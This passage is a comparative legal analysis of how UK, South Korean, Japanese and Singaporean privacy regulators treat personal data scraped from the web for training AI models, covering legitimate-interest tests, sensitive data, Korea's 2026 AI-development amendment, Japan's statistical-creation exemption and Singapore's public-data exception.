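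A developer may rely on a commercial interest, such as selling access to a model, or even on a generic, trivial or controversial one, though such an interest is less likely to pass the balancing test or override someone's objection. A benefit to society is harder to prove. The ICO asked in January how a developer can ensure that later uses of its model respect people's rights if it does not know what those uses will be. A company that says its model will advance medical research would have to show that people use it for that. Commercial gain is therefore easier to prove, but it counts for less when weighed against the interests of the people whose data the developer used.

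### Licence terms that someone enforces

How much a developer can show about later uses of a model depends on how it releases the model. If it runs the model on its own platform, the ICO expects it to have complete control over how the model is used. If customers reach the model through an API, a connection that lets their software send it requests, the developer can restrict queries, monitor use and write limits into contracts. If the developer releases the model's parameters for download, users run their own copies, and the developer may have no way of knowing what they do with them.

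Some respondents, particularly from industry, argued that licences and terms of use solved this problem for downloadable models. The ICO accepts these as a safeguard only if they contain data protection requirements and the developer makes sure that users meet those requirements. A clause forbidding users to extract personal data would carry little weight in the balancing test if the developer never found out who broke it.

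This approach favours models that stay on the developer's own servers. Yet outsiders can test a downloadable model for memorized personal data far more freely than one they can only question through a website, where the developer may filter the answers. The ICO gives developers credit for keeping control of a model but no comparable credit for opening it to inspection.

### Poor transparency can fail the test

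The ICO found that many developers did not meet even their basic duties under Article 14 of the UK GDPR, which requires an organisation to inform people when it obtains their data from another source. Its 2024 blog post, *Generative AI developers, it’s time to tell people*, described a "serious lack of transparency", especially about training data. The ICO says a developer is likely to struggle with the balancing test if it tells people too little for them to exercise their rights.

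Developers cannot fill the gap by pointing out that everyone scrapes. The ICO's full consultation response (2024) lists this argument among several misconceptions. Common practice does not establish what people reasonably expect, particularly when a company uses data years after someone provided it for another purpose. The response also corrects the belief that data protection law covers only "personally identifiable information", the category on which many developers focus their compliance work.

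The ICO wants developers to give people and publishers accessible, specific information about what personal data they have collected, and it expects them to test whether their measures work. Including publishers makes sense because the cycling club's secretary might find the club's site on a list of scraped websites and tell the member who had heart surgery. A general statement that a model learned from "publicly available sources" would help neither of them. But transparency alone cannot satisfy the balancing test, and the ICO received little evidence that other protective measures worked.

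### Sensitive data without the search-engine comparison

The ICO is more sceptical than the EDPB about comparing AI developers with search engines. Some respondents argued that both crawl the web, so court decisions in favour of search engines should protect developers too. The ICO agreed that the collection is similar but warned developers not to assume that the same reasoning applies. It pointed out that generative models create something new from the collected data, and that developers' current practices make information harder to remove than it is from search results.

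This matters most for sensitive data, which the UK GDPR calls special category data. Civil society groups told the ICO that they could hardly see how a developer would ever meet an Article 9 exception. Jameson's *Mind the gap*, a lawyer's October 2026 comparison of UK and EU expectations, also says that no exception fits model development neatly. The EDPB addresses this with limited leeway that it draws from the search-engine ruling, but the ICO's 2024 response gave UK developers no such assurance.

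### Recognised legitimate interests

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 created the recognised legitimate interests, which need no balancing test. According to the law firm A&O Shearman's *New And Updated UK Guidance On Recognised Legitimate Interest* (2026), they form a seventh legal basis, and the ICO published guidance on them and on ordinary legitimate interests on 23 March 2026. The new basis covers five situations:

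- disclosing data to a body that needs it for a public task
- national security, public security and defence
- emergencies
- crime prevention
- safeguarding

AI training is not on the list, though a company building a fraud detector might argue that its training data is necessary for preventing crime. The developer of a general chatbot could hardly make that argument just because some customers use the chatbot to investigate fraud. Ministers can amend the list by regulations, so they could add AI development without another Act of Parliament.

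The 2025 Act also names direct marketing, administrative transfers within a corporate group and IT security as examples of ordinary legitimate interests. Organisations can assume that these purposes are legitimate, but they still have to carry out the balancing test. AI training is not among these examples either, so a developer has to argue every part of the test. The EU's governments want to name AI development in the GDPR and keep the balancing test. The UK has removed the balancing test for a few purposes, but AI development is not one of them.

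### The 2026 expectations and the coming code

In January 2026, ministers asked the ICO for a plan to enable safe AI-powered innovation. The ICO (2026) replied in May that it was providing regulatory certainty and improving standards. On 8 October it published new expectations for developers of generative models, covering lawful basis, transparency, people's rights, sensitive data and whether models contain personal data. Jameson finds that UK and EU guidance broadly agree but differ on documentation, practical detail and sensitive data.

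On the same day, the ICO announced that ten large developers, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, had changed their practices or promised to. DIGIT's *ICO Secures Better Data Protection from AI Developers* (2026) lists clearer information, better ways for people to exercise their rights, and tougher assessments of safeguards. Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* gives details for two companies. Anthropic updated its privacy policy for people who do not use its products, and Apple will add its training purposes, safety measures and exclusion filters to its legitimate interests assessment. Neither change involves explaining why the company could not have used other data. Developers may have written such explanations, but they do not have to publish them.

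The ICO also conceded that current training practices present "technical challenges" for compliance with UK data protection law, and said it was raising these "boundaries of the law" with the government. Developers still have to comply, but this concession may make it harder for the ICO to punish a company for following the industry's usual methods.

A statutory code could give the ICO's expectations more force. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code* (2026) explains that regulations in force since 12 May 2026 require the ICO to prepare a code of practice on AI and automated decision-making, including a part on children's data. The regulations place no new duties on businesses, and the firm does not expect the code to take effect until 2027. Courts will then have to take the code into account in relevant cases, and the ICO will have to do so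 in enforcement. The ICO's 2024 position on necessity does not have this status. If the ICO writes it into the code, courts as well as the regulator would have to consider it when a developer cannot explain why it needed scraped data.

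## South Korea: a guide for public data and a new route for AI development

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) published a guide on scraped training data in July 2024, five months before the EDPB's Opinion and the ICO's final position on necessity. In August 2026 parliament added a second route for AI development, under which the PIPC approves individual projects in advance. That route is mainly for data that companies already hold about their customers, so a developer that scrapes the web will usually still depend on the older rule and the guide.

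### An interest that clearly prevails

The *Personal Information Protection Act* (2011), published in a bilingual edition by the state-run Korea Legislation Research Institute (KLRI), is the statute behind both routes. Article 15(1) lists the grounds on which an organisation may collect and use personal data. Item 6, legitimate interest, applies if the organisation needs to process the data to achieve its legitimate interest and that interest clearly takes precedence over the data subject's rights. The processing must also have a considerable connection with the interest and stay within a reasonable scope.

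South Korea requires the developer's interest to "clearly" outweigh the data subject's, so a developer fails if the two weigh about the same or if its own interest prevails only narrowly. Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR doesn't include the word "clearly". Under that article, a developer fails if the data subject's interests override its own, so on a literal reading it may proceed when the two weigh about the same.

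Two other differences in wording matter less. The GDPR lets a developer rely on a third party's interest, while the Korean item mentions only the organisation's own. The GDPR also weighs the data subject's interests and rights, but the Korean item refers only to rights, which could leave out a person's wish not to have an old news story resurface.

Article 3 of the Act also requires an organisation to collect only the minimum data it needs. If anonymised data would serve the purpose, the organisation should try to use that, and otherwise pseudonymised data. A developer therefore has to consider whether it needs the names in a text before it weighs the interests involved.

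### What the 2024 guide treats as public

The law firm Shin & Kim's *개인정보보호위원회, ‘AI 개발서비스를 위한 공개된 개인정보 처리 안내서’ 배포* (2024) summarises the guide in which the PIPC identifies Article 15(1)6 as the practical legal basis for training on public data. Personal data counts as public if anyone can lawfully access it. The PIPC lists websites, blogs, Wikipedia, Common Crawl, publications, broadcasts and legally required disclosures as examples. It excludes private conversations and anything open only to some people.

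Data can be public under the guide no matter who published it. The cycling club's news about its member's heart surgery counts, although she never chose to post it. In the EDPB's favourable example of a text model, by contrast, the data subjects had made the content public themselves. The Korean definition suits ordinary web crawls much better, but it only determines which data the guide covers. Whether the member could foresee the use still matters at the balancing stage.

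The guide applies to training and to the finished service, because users may type personal data into prompts and receive personal data in answers. It can also apply to foreign developers, for instance if they offer services to people in South Korea.

### How the PIPC applies the three parts

For the purpose part of the test, the PIPC accepts a developer's commercial interest together with the resulting social benefits. This partly makes up for the statute not mentioning third parties. The developer should define its purpose as specifically as it can.

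The necessity part is easier to meet than its British equivalent. The ICO expects a developer to explain why other sources of data would not be suitable. The PIPC expects the developer to assess for itself whether the data has a considerable connection with its interest and whether the collection stays within a reasonable scope. It recommends setting collection criteria in advance to suit the model's purpose and leaving out data with no considerable connection to it. A company building a medical assistant should therefore leave out the cycling club's data. But a company building a general chatbot could argue that its model needs everyday local writing, and the guide gives little basis for rejecting that argument.

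Most of the analysis is in the balancing part. The developer considers the nature of the data, how wide an audience it had, how the developer processes it, whether the data subject could foresee this processing, and what the developer does to protect her rights. It satisfies the condition if its interest clearly prevails, either from the start or after it adopts safeguards that reduce the risk.

Safeguards can satisfy the word "clearly" in the statute, so in practice it requires developers to take more precautions. The Korean test is therefore less strict than its wording suggests. The outcome also depends on how well the safeguards work, which the developer is the first to judge.

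### Optional safeguards and data subjects' rights

The PIPC recommends technical and organisational safeguards to developers that cannot easily show that their interest clearly prevails. It does not require every measure in the guide, but a developer that needs safeguards to pass the balancing test breaks the law if it adopts too few.

The law firm Shin & Kim thinks it is unclear in most cases whether a developer meets the conditions of Article 15(1)6, so it advises clients to adopt the measures actively and then consult the PIPC. This advice makes the optional list of measures nearly a standard, though it is not clear exactly how much of it is enough.

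The balancing test also takes data subjects' rights into account. Article 4 of the Act gives people the right to find out whether an organisation is processing their data, obtain a copy, have the data corrected or erased, and have the processing suspended. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the PIPC expects developers that rely on legitimate interest to offer feasible ways of exercising these rights and to explain any technical limits clearly. Because developers need only offer what is feasible for a trained model, a person who asks for deletion after training may receive only an explanation.

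### What the 2025 guidelines add

On 6 August 2025 the PIPC issued broader guidelines on generative AI, covering a project from setting its objective to operation. They confirm that developers can rely on Article 15(1)6 for public data, and they group the safeguards into three levels.

Shin & Kim report that, at the data level, developers should exclude public content that its publisher has explicitly marked against scraping, and should remove, pseudonymise or anonymise sensitive data before training. Baker McKenzie adds that the PIPC wants developers to pseudonymise or anonymise data immediately after collection and to remove high-risk identifiers such as resident registration numbers, bank account numbers and credit card numbers. The state assigns each resident a 13-digit registration number, and anyone who obtains it can do far more harm than they could with an email address.

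Software can find such numbers more easily than news of the club member's surgery. The guidelines also understate the law on health data. The Act restricts sensitive data separately from Article 15, and 최 (2026) reports in *개보위, 개인정보 '반복 동의' 완화하는 법 개정 검토⋯"12월 혁신 방안 발표* that the PIPC intends to keep requiring separate consent for health and biometric data. Legitimate interest alone therefore does not cover news of a heart operation. Removing that news before training is more than good practice, but by then the crawler has already collected it. The same problem led the EDPB to draw on the search-engine ruling.

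The rule on marked content protects people only if the website's owner has objected. Asia Business Daily's *Guidelines for the Processing of Personal Information for Generative AI Development* reports a broader PIPC warning that indiscriminate scraping can infringe people's rights even if the data is public, so the lack of a notice does not by itself make a crawl lawful.

At the model level, the PIPC recommends that developers minimise memorisation, defend against attacks that try to reconstruct training data, and use fine-tuning, which is further training that changes how a model responds. At the system level, it recommends access controls, filters on user inputs and model outputs, and extra protection when a model is connected to an outside database. These later measures reduce the chance that personal data left in the dataset will surface.

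The guidelines are not legally binding, but Baker McKenzie expects them to influence investigations and to give a defence to companies that can show they complied. The firm recommends that companies using public data assess necessity, proportionality and safeguards in writing and keep records of tests. The PIPC could ask for these documents in an inspection like those it made of AI companies in 2024.

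### The 2026 amendment

Companies had a separate complaint about reusing data they already held. A business that had collected customers' data with their consent or to perform a contract needed separate consent or another legal basis to use it for a new purpose. It could anonymise or pseudonymise the data, but this often spoils video, audio and natural speech for training. For example, blurring every face in a street video may hide where pedestrians are looking, which a delivery robot needs to learn.

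Some companies obtained temporary permission through the regulatory sandbox, a programme that suspends some rules for a trial. PIPC's *The PIPA Amendment Bill for AI Development Passed at the National Assembly* (2026) gives self-driving robots and the prevention of voice phishing (fraud by telephone) as examples. It argues that exemptions in laws meant to promote industry did not protect privacy enough, and that the data protection statute needed its own rule.

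Members of the two largest parties each proposed a bill in early 2025, and a parliamentary committee merged the two, as described in Shin & Kim's *「개인정보 보호법」 개정안 국회 정무위원회 통과* (2026). The National Assembly passed the merged bill on 20 August 2026. According to 장's *AI 개인정보 특례 내년 3월 시행…기업들, 데이터 관리체계 손질해야* (2026), the government promulgated it on 8 September as Act No. 21910, and it takes effect on 9 March 2027.

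The law firm BKL's *National Assembly Passes PIPA Amendment* (2026) explains the new Articles 28-12 to 28-15. Any organisation that has lawfully collected personal data may use it beyond the original purpose to develop or improve AI, if the PIPC approves and the project meets all of these conditions:

- Anonymised or pseudonymised data would make it difficult to develop the technology.
- The organisation applies safeguards that meet standards in a presidential decree, such as processing the data in a secured environment.
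- The purpose includes the public interest, the protection of data subjects or third parties, or a social benefit, and there is a manifestly low risk of unjustly infringing people's interests.

The PIPC's English press release puts "or" between two of the conditions, difficulty in using anonymised data and the public interest, which suggests that meeting either is enough. BKL says an applicant must satisfy every condition, and KLRI read the earlier bills the same way.

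### What the PIPC has to decide

The PIPC decides whether a project meets the conditions and may attach further ones. It also decides which of the Act's ordinary protections to lift. The law lists the protections the PIPC can lift, including the limits on using data for a new purpose, the duty to tell people where an organisation got their data, and the restrictions on sensitive data and identification numbers. Parliament's Legislation and Judiciary Committee added wording to make clear that approval does not lift all of them automatically.

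Riskier projects need an assessment of risk factors before the PIPC decides. After deciding, the PIPC must publish the applicant's identity, the main matters it reviewed and a summary of any risk assessment. The applicant must describe the use in its privacy policy.

The PIPC then supervises the project and can demand documents. It must restrict the processing entirely if, for example, the company obtained approval by deceit, broke a condition, or failed to start within six months without good reason. If training has already finished, stopping use of the dataset may leave the model unchanged, unless the PIPC finds that the model itself holds personal data.

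Many details are still open, and the PIPC is taking comments from 23 November 2026 to 4 January 2027 on a draft decree (이, 2026, *개인정보위, AI 개발 특례 시행령 입법예고…안전조치·심의절차 구체화*). The draft would require companies to name a responsible person and to destroy the data once they no longer need it (박, 2026, *AI 개발에 개인정보 이용 시 책임자 지정…필요성 소멸 시 정보 파기해야*).

### Why scraped data mostly stays under Article 15(1)6

The amendment covers new uses of data an organisation already has. BKL points out that collecting new data, or giving data to third parties, needs separate analysis. A developer that scrapes the web to train a model is collecting new data, and training is the original purpose of that collection. The developer therefore needs a legal basis for the collection itself, normally Article 15(1)6 for public data.

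The developer cannot avoid this requirement by scraping first and applying afterwards. If the collection failed the test in Article 15(1)6 and had no other legal basis, the data was not lawfully collected, and the amendment does not apply to it.

The guide and the new route may overlap in some cases. Suppose a company lawfully scraped shop websites to compare prices and now wants to train a model on the customer reviews it gathered. Training would be a new purpose for data it already holds, so the new route's wording seems to cover it. The company would still have to show a public or social benefit and explain why it needed the reviewers' names. Few companies are likely to do this if they could scrape the reviews again for training and assess their own legitimate interest under the guide.

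### Self-assessment or prior approval

The table compares the two routes for a developer.

| | Article 15(1)6 and the guides | The 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Typical data | Pages that anyone can lawfully open | Recordings, images or text already collected for another purpose |
| Acceptable purpose | Any legitimate interest, including a commercial one | Must include a public interest, protection of people, or a social benefit |
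| Who decides before training | The developer | The PIPC |
| What the PIPC sees | Whatever it obtains by asking or inspecting | The application, any risk assessment, and later records |
| What the public sees | The developer's own notices | Those notices, the applicant's name, the main matters reviewed and a summary of any risk assessment |

Self-assessment is faster because the developer can start as soon as it finishes the assessment, while an applicant for approval has to prepare a file and wait for the commission's decision. Under the statute published by KLRI, the PIPC has nine commissioners, of whom only the chair and vice-chair are standing members. KLRI's *Legal Frameworks for Enhancing the Lawfulness of Personal Data Processing* (2025), a study of the bills, notes that the full commission would take these decisions and warns that it needs more staff to prepare them and to supervise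 projects afterwards. The amendment allows a simplified review for projects substantially similar to approved ones, which should help with repeated improvements to the same service but not with anything new.

Approval gives a company more certainty than the guide does. An approved company knows before training which rules apply to it, though it can later lose its approved status. A company that relies on the guide may learn that it misjudged the balance of interests only after it has spent its computing budget. Kyunghoon Bae, then head of LG AI Research and co-chair of the council advising the PIPC, welcomed the guide for reducing legal uncertainty, as PPC Land's *South Korea establishes AI privacy framework with new guidelines* reports. The guide did settle which legal basis developers should use, but more than a year later KLRI found that developers named the unclear legal basis other than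 consent as their greatest difficulty. In July 2026 the PIPC announced a support scheme to address legal uncertainty in AI development, according to 방 (2026), *개보위, AI개발 리스크 해소 '안심 지원 체계' 구축*.

The two routes differ most in what the regulator can see. A bank that wants to train a fraud detector on its customers' calls has to explain its plans to the PIPC, which publishes a summary. A developer that trains on web pages about millions of strangers faces neither requirement, even though those people, unlike the bank's customers, may not know which company to complain to. The reason for the difference is that the calls were private and the pages were public, but this reason can be weak when someone else published the information, as in the club member's case. The PIPC could narrow the gap without approving every crawl by requiring developers to publish a summary of their balancing assessment,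 much as the PIPC must publish a summary of each approved project.

### Korean criticism of the new route

KLRI reports that some critics doubt the country needs a route for original data when pseudonymised data is already available for training. They fear that a broad exception for AI could make the rest of the Act ineffective, and they doubt that anyone can judge "public interest" or "social benefit" concretely. Others fear that these terms will exclude too many projects. KLRI responds that a profit-making project can qualify if its wider effects benefit society.

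On that reading, companies could claim a social benefit for almost any useful product, so the words would not restrict much. The requirement that development be difficult with anonymised or pseudonymised data is stricter, and KLRI thinks most organisations would struggle to meet it. How widely the route can be used will depend largely on how much evidence of that difficulty the PIPC demands. KLRI also reports that companies worry published decisions could reveal their AI strategy.

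The sandbox has had other problems that the new route may share. The patent attorney 권 (2026), in *AI, 안전 검증하면서 혁신으로 나아가야*, writes that recurring excessive conditions, unclear measures of success and slow changes to the law led the government to issue common operating rules in 2025. One trial, whose approval began in May 2026, involves filming trauma rooms, where many patients are unconscious, and asking for their consent afterwards. 권 points out that patients, pedestrians and people on the other end of a phone call never applied to take part in such trials, and calls for regulators to publish failures and the reasons for stopping as well as successes. The amendment requires the PIPC to publish what it reviewed, but BKL describes no step for hearing from the people in the recordings before the PIPC decides.

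The PIPC plans to announce a wider reform in December 2026 that would make the legal bases other than consent more flexible for ordinary personal data. In an online discussion the PIPC held beforehand, 94% of 1,333 participants said clear notice and the ability to refuse at any time mattered more than prior consent, according to 최. Developers who scrape strangers' data would find it hard to provide either the notice or the ability to refuse.

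## Japan and Singapore: exemptions from consent

Japan does not require a developer to weigh its interest against people's rights when it scrapes ordinary personal data, and Singapore does not require this when the data is already available to the public. South Korea, by contrast, requires the developer to show that its interest clearly outweighs the rights of the people in its data. The debate in Japan is therefore mostly about sensitive data and data transfers between companies, while in Singapore it is mainly about pages behind a paywall or login.

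### What Japan allows now

Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission (PPC), which has the same English name as South Korea's regulator, enforces the Act on the Protection of Personal Information. Japan's parliament amended the Act in July 2026, but most of the changes have not taken effect, so the older rules still govern scraping.

Under the older rules, a developer can collect ordinary personal data, such as the mobile number of the cycling club's secretary on the club's website, without consent if it specifies its purpose and makes that purpose known. Publishing the purpose online is enough, so the developer doesn't have to find the people whose data it has scraped. The EDPB expects developers to compare a wide crawl with a narrower one, and the ICO expects them to explain why licensed data would not do, but the older rules require neither. The developer must not obtain data by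 deceit or other improper means, and it must keep to its stated purpose.

Adults in Japan would also find it hard to stop the developer afterwards. They can generally make a company stop using their data only if certain preconditions hold, such as a breach of the Act. Under the GDPR, a person can object first, and the developer then has to justify continuing. According to the law firm A&O Shearman's *Amendments to the Act on the Protection of Personal Information promulgated* (2026), the amended Act will remove these preconditions for children under 16.

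The Act requires consent for sensitive data, which it calls "special care-required personal information". This includes race, creed, medical history, a criminal record and having been the victim of a crime. An existing exception covers sensitive data made public by the data subject, a public body, a news organisation or one of a few other listed publishers. A developer can therefore scrape a newspaper's report of a minister's illness. The exception does not cover the news of the club member's heart surgery, because a cycling club is not a listed publisher, and the developer has no practical way of obtaining her consent.

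Giving personal data to another company also generally requires consent, which affects anyone who compiles a scraped dataset and passes it on. The main alternative is an opt-out procedure, which lets a company supply data as long as it stops when the data subject asks. One Asia Lawyers' *Overview and Key Points of the Amendments to the APPI* (2026) describes how list brokers have used the procedure to sell personal data to people engaged in unlawful conduct. The amended Act will require suppliers to check who the recipient is and how it intends to use the data. They do not have to check if the data subject or a public authority had already made the data public, so the requirement will not cover much of what a crawler collects.

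### The 2023 notice to OpenAI

In June 2023, about six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the PPC sent the company a notice about its handling of personal data. It reminded OpenAI not to collect sensitive data without consent, whether about its users or anyone else, unless an exception applied. For data that OpenAI collected for training, the PPC asked it to do four things:

1. Make the necessary efforts to keep sensitive data out of what it collects.
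2. Reduce any sensitive data that gets in, as far and as soon as possible after collection.
3. If it still finds sensitive data, delete it or make the people unidentifiable before turning the material into a training dataset.
4. Stop collecting sensitive data from particular sites or third parties if the data subject or the PPC asks, unless it has a legitimate reason to refuse.

The PPC also asked OpenAI to announce in Japanese what it uses personal data for, and warned that it might take further measures.

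Read literally, the Act prohibits a developer from collecting the sentence about the heart surgery. The PPC asked OpenAI only to try to avoid collecting such sentences and to remove any it did collect. These steps closely resemble those the EDPB proposed three years later for sensitive data that gets through a filter. The EDPB looked for a legal justification in a court ruling on search engines, while the PPC did not explain why a developer that took the steps would comply with the consent rule. A developer that followed the notice could reasonably expect the PPC not to take action against it, but had no clear legal ground for collecting the sensitive data its filters missed.

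### The new exemption for statistical creation

The PPC reviews the Act roughly every three years. It began the latest review in November 2023 and published its reform policy on 9 January 2026. The Cabinet approved a bill in April, the Diet passed it on 10 July, and the government promulgated it on 17 July as Act No. 56 of 2026. The law firm Miyake's *個人情報保護法等改正法案と生成AI* (2026) notes that the bill does not mention generative AI, although it affects the collection of training data, model development and fine-tuning.

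It affects AI through an exemption for "statistical creation" in Articles 30-2 and 31-3. A&O Shearman explains the term as producing statistics or other analytical results from large datasets, where the risk to individuals is low and the PPC's rules specify the activity. AI training can qualify if it fits this description, but the PPC has not yet written the rules that will determine which kinds of AI development do.

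The exemption lets a developer collect sensitive data that is already public, and lets an organisation give personal data to another, without consent. In both cases, the data may be used only for statistical creation. Organisations that rely on the exemption must publish certain information, including who is collecting or supplying the data and what statistical work they plan. If one organisation gives data to another, they must agree in writing that it is for statistical creation alone, and the recipient may not pass it on. One Asia Lawyers' account of the surcharge rules indicates that a developer that collected public sensitive data itself may pass it on, but only under the same exemption.

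| | Until the main changes take effect | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting ordinary data | No consent if the developer states its purpose | The same |
| Collecting sensitive data from a public page | Consent, unless a listed publisher or the data subject made it public | No consent if the developer uses it only for statistical creation and publishes its plan |
| Giving data to another company | Consent or the opt-out procedure, with few exceptions | Also possible without consent for statistical creation, under a written agreement |
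| Payments the PPC can demand | None | A surcharge, if five conditions hold |

Under the new rules, a developer could collect the news of the member's heart surgery without asking her, and it would no longer matter that a cycling club had posted it. She could learn from the developer's published plan that a named company was training a model on public web pages, but she would still have to guess that one of those pages was about her.

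A second new exception removes the need for consent when the circumstances of collection make it clear that a use does not go against the data subject's wishes or harm her rights. The PPC's examples include a booking website that gives a guest's name to the hotel. The exception is close to the European idea of reasonable expectations, but developers who scrape will find it hard to use because, unlike the booking website, they have only the contents of a page to show what the data subject wants.

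### Surcharges and starting dates

Until now the PPC has had no power to demand money. A company risked criminal penalties only if it went on breaking the law after the PPC had ordered it to stop. Under the new Article 148-3, the PPC will be able to order a surcharge that corresponds to what the company received, provided that all of these conditions hold:

- The breach is of a listed type, such as breaking the rules on statistical creation.
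- The company received money or something else of value for the breach, or for ending it.
- It did not take reasonable care to prevent the breach.
- The harm to people's rights and interests is significant.
- The breach affects more than 1,000 people.

A web crawl will almost always affect more than 1,000 people, but the condition about money is harder to apply to AI. In the PPC's examples, companies sell the data on or use it to earn money from advertising services for clients, so it is fairly clear how much they earned from the breach. If a developer instead collected sensitive data for training and also used it to help its chatbot answer questions about named people, customers would pay for the chatbot as a whole, and someone would have to work out how much of that income came from the breach. The Cabinet has yet to decide how to calculate the surcharge.

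The list of breaches that can lead to a surcharge may also have a gap. In A&O Shearman's broad description, it covers violations of the new exemption and the improper acquisition of data, but not violations of the basic rule in Article 20(2) against collecting sensitive data without consent. A developer that relied on the exemption but exceeded it could therefore face a surcharge, while one that scraped health data without ever invoking the exemption might not, unless the PPC treated the scraping itself as improper.

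Heavier criminal penalties and new offences of improper acquisition apply from 17 January 2027. The Cabinet will choose a date no later than 17 July 2028 for the rest, including the exemption and the surcharge. Until the exemption takes effect, a developer that wants health data from the web needs consent or one of the older exceptions, and the notice to OpenAI remains a useful guide to what the PPC expects. Miyake describes the reform as opening the entrance to data use while strengthening control at the exit, and apart from the criminal provisions, both changes are due to take effect together.

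### The dispute in the Diet

The exemption was the most disputed part of the bill. Miyake, which covered the committee debates, reports that members argued most about whether companies should be able to collect and share sensitive data without consent when the data may include a person's medical history along with their name and address.

The critics' concern about names is hard to answer. A company studying how often patients recover from heart surgery may need to link several records about each patient, but it can do that as well with a code as with a name, and it rarely needs an address. South Korea's new route deals with this by requiring the applicant to show that using anonymised or pseudonymised data would make development difficult. The Japanese exemption, as the law firms describe it, has no such condition. It also lets an organisation start once it has published its plan and signed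 any necessary agreement, whereas a Korean company has to wait for the regulator's approval.

The government can reply that the purpose limits matter more than the form of the data, because a company that uses medical histories only to produce statistics makes no decision about any patient. This holds only if companies keep to that purpose and keep the data secure, since a stolen file with names in it does the same harm whatever the company meant to use it for.

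Miyake lists other subjects of debate, including medical information, the risk of re-identifying people after AI training, and whether companies should delete sensitive data or protect it with privacy-enhancing technologies (methods of analysing data without exposing the records). Each house attached a 14-point resolution to the bill. The resolutions are not law, but Miyake expects them to strongly influence the rules and guidelines that will fill in the details.

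### Singapore's exception for public data

Singapore's Personal Data Protection Act 2012 allows organisations to collect, use and disclose publicly available personal data without consent. The regulator, the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), explains how this applies to scraping in its guidelines on generative AI, published in final form on 20 July 2026 (PDPC, 2026).

The guidelines are not legally binding, and the Act prevails if the two conflict. The law firm Rajah & Tann Asia (2026) still expects the guidelines to play a key role when the PDPC assesses whether an organisation has broken the Act.

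In Singapore, a developer can rely on the exception to scrape personal data from any page that anyone can open without restriction. The exception applies regardless of who published the data, so it covers both the cycling club's secretary, who chose to publish a phone number, and the member, who did not choose to publish anything. It also covers health data, because Singapore's Act has no separate category of sensitive data with its own consent rule. In Japan, a developer needs consent to scrape the same news item until the new exemption takes effect.

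The exception covers only consent, so a developer must separately check that its scraping complies with the website's terms of use, copyright licences and the criminal law. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *PDPC issues Advisory Guidelines on Use of Personal Data in Generative AI* (2026) also describes duties that continue after collection. People can ask to access or correct their data, and a developer that keeps training data for future models should regularly review whether it still needs the personal data in it. But people whose data the developer scraped under the exception cannot withdraw consent, because they never gave it.

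### Digital barriers

A digital barrier is a technical or financial measure that meaningfully restricts access to data. The PDPC's examples include paywalls, registration, passwords, and tools that detect and block automated programs. After the consultation, it expanded the list to include controls based on a visitor's location or eligibility.

A barrier does not by itself take data out of the exception. The developer has to consider four factors:

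- what the barrier is for, for example earning money from the data
- whether the public at large can still reach the data or only a specific group can
- how many steps access takes and how complex they are
- whether the same data is available elsewhere without restriction

Drew Network Asia's *Advisory guidelines on use of personal data in generative AI now open* (2026) gives three examples from the June draft of data that counts as public despite a barrier to access. Official registers qualify even if they charge a fee, because any member of the public can still obtain the data. News sites that offer a few free articles a month qualify because their paywalls exist to make money. Large forums that anyone may join qualify because registering is not burdensome enough to suggest that the data is private.

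White (2026), in *Singapore launches AI training data guidelines, expands PETs resources*, describes the final version differently, as excluding any data behind a digital barrier. The law firm Stephenson Harwood, in *Singapore's PDPC issues new advisory guidance on use of personal data* (2026), says it requires a case-by-case assessment of the facts, and Rahmat Lim & Partners and Rajah & Tann Asia agree. Their reading is more plausible, because the four factors would serve no purpose if any barrier were enough to exclude the data.

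The factors work well for a patients' forum that admits people only after a doctor confirms their diagnosis. Its posts are probably not public, because only a specific group can read them and joining takes real effort. The factors work less well for a CAPTCHA. Every human visitor can get past one, so the public can still reach the data, and a developer could argue that the exception therefore applies. Yet using a CAPTCHA is about as plain a refusal of scraping as a website can give. In the EU, the EDPB tells developers to exclude such sites.

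The PDPC advises people and organisations that put personal data online but do not want others to scrape it to set up appropriate digital barriers. A robots.txt file may not count as a barrier, because crawlers can ignore it. The cycling club would need a login that only members can get, because its news would probably still be public if anyone could open an account. The member who had the surgery could not set this up herself and would have to persuade the club's volunteers to do it.

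The fourth factor weakens even a good barrier. If someone copied a post from the patients' forum to an open blog, perhaps in breach of the forum's rules, a developer could cite the blog as evidence that the data was available elsewhere. The patient would then lose the barrier's protection because of someone else's action.

### From notifying the website to keeping a record

In the June draft, the PDPC called it best practice for a developer to notify the organisation whose barrier it wanted to get past. According to DSCI's *Proposed Advisory Guidelines on Use of Personal Data in Generative AI* (2026), a brief from an Indian industry body, the organisation could then have allowed access, or refused it and strengthened its barrier to signal that the data was not public. If the two sides could not agree, they could have taken the dispute to the PDPC.

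The notice would have given websites a chance to object before collection and produced some evidence outside the developer's own files. Companies argued that websites would use it to add restrictions and so defeat the exception, and the trade association BSA (2026) asked the PDPC to remove the step.

The PDPC appears to have done so, since the law firms' accounts of the final version do not mention notification and describe a written record instead. A developer that relies on the exception even though it is reasonably arguable that data behind a barrier is not public must explain its reasoning in a data protection impact assessment or another document, and produce this if the PDPC asks. White also reports that the PDPC replied to the companies that it would require those using the exception to explain their purpose and the steps they take to reduce risks.

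The change moves the check from the website operator to the regulator. A notified operator would have known its own barrier and users, and would have had a reason to reply. The PDPC will see the record only if something leads it to ask, and the operator may never learn that it has a reason to complain. The developer also decides whether the point is arguable enough to need a record, so a confident or careless developer may not keep one.

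### Whether "reasonable" brings balancing back

Even when the exception applies, section 18 of the Act limits organisations to purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate in the circumstances, and limits how much data they may use for those purposes. This partly resembles the European test, since it requires a proper purpose and leaves room to argue that a developer took too much. Because Singapore has no special rule for sensitive data, section 18 is also the main place where the nature of the club member's news could count in her favour.

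The test in section 18 is whether a reasonable person would consider the use appropriate, and the developer does not have to show that its interest outweighs the interests of the people in the data. The PDPC has written guidelines to help developers scrape open pages for generative AI, so it evidently regards this as an appropriate purpose in most cases. Section 18 would then matter mainly for unusual purposes. A company that scraped club websites to build a list of people with heart trouble and sold it to insurers would probably fail the test, even if every page was open, whereas a company that trained a general chatbot on the same pages would probably pass.

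In principle, one person's circumstances could make a difference. A man whose violent former partner is looking for him has an obvious reason to keep a page with his new address out of a chatbot's training data. Under the GDPR, he could object on that ground, and the developer would have to answer him. Under section 18, he would have to argue that using the data was inappropriate from the start, and a regulator judging the crawl as a whole might give his case little weight.

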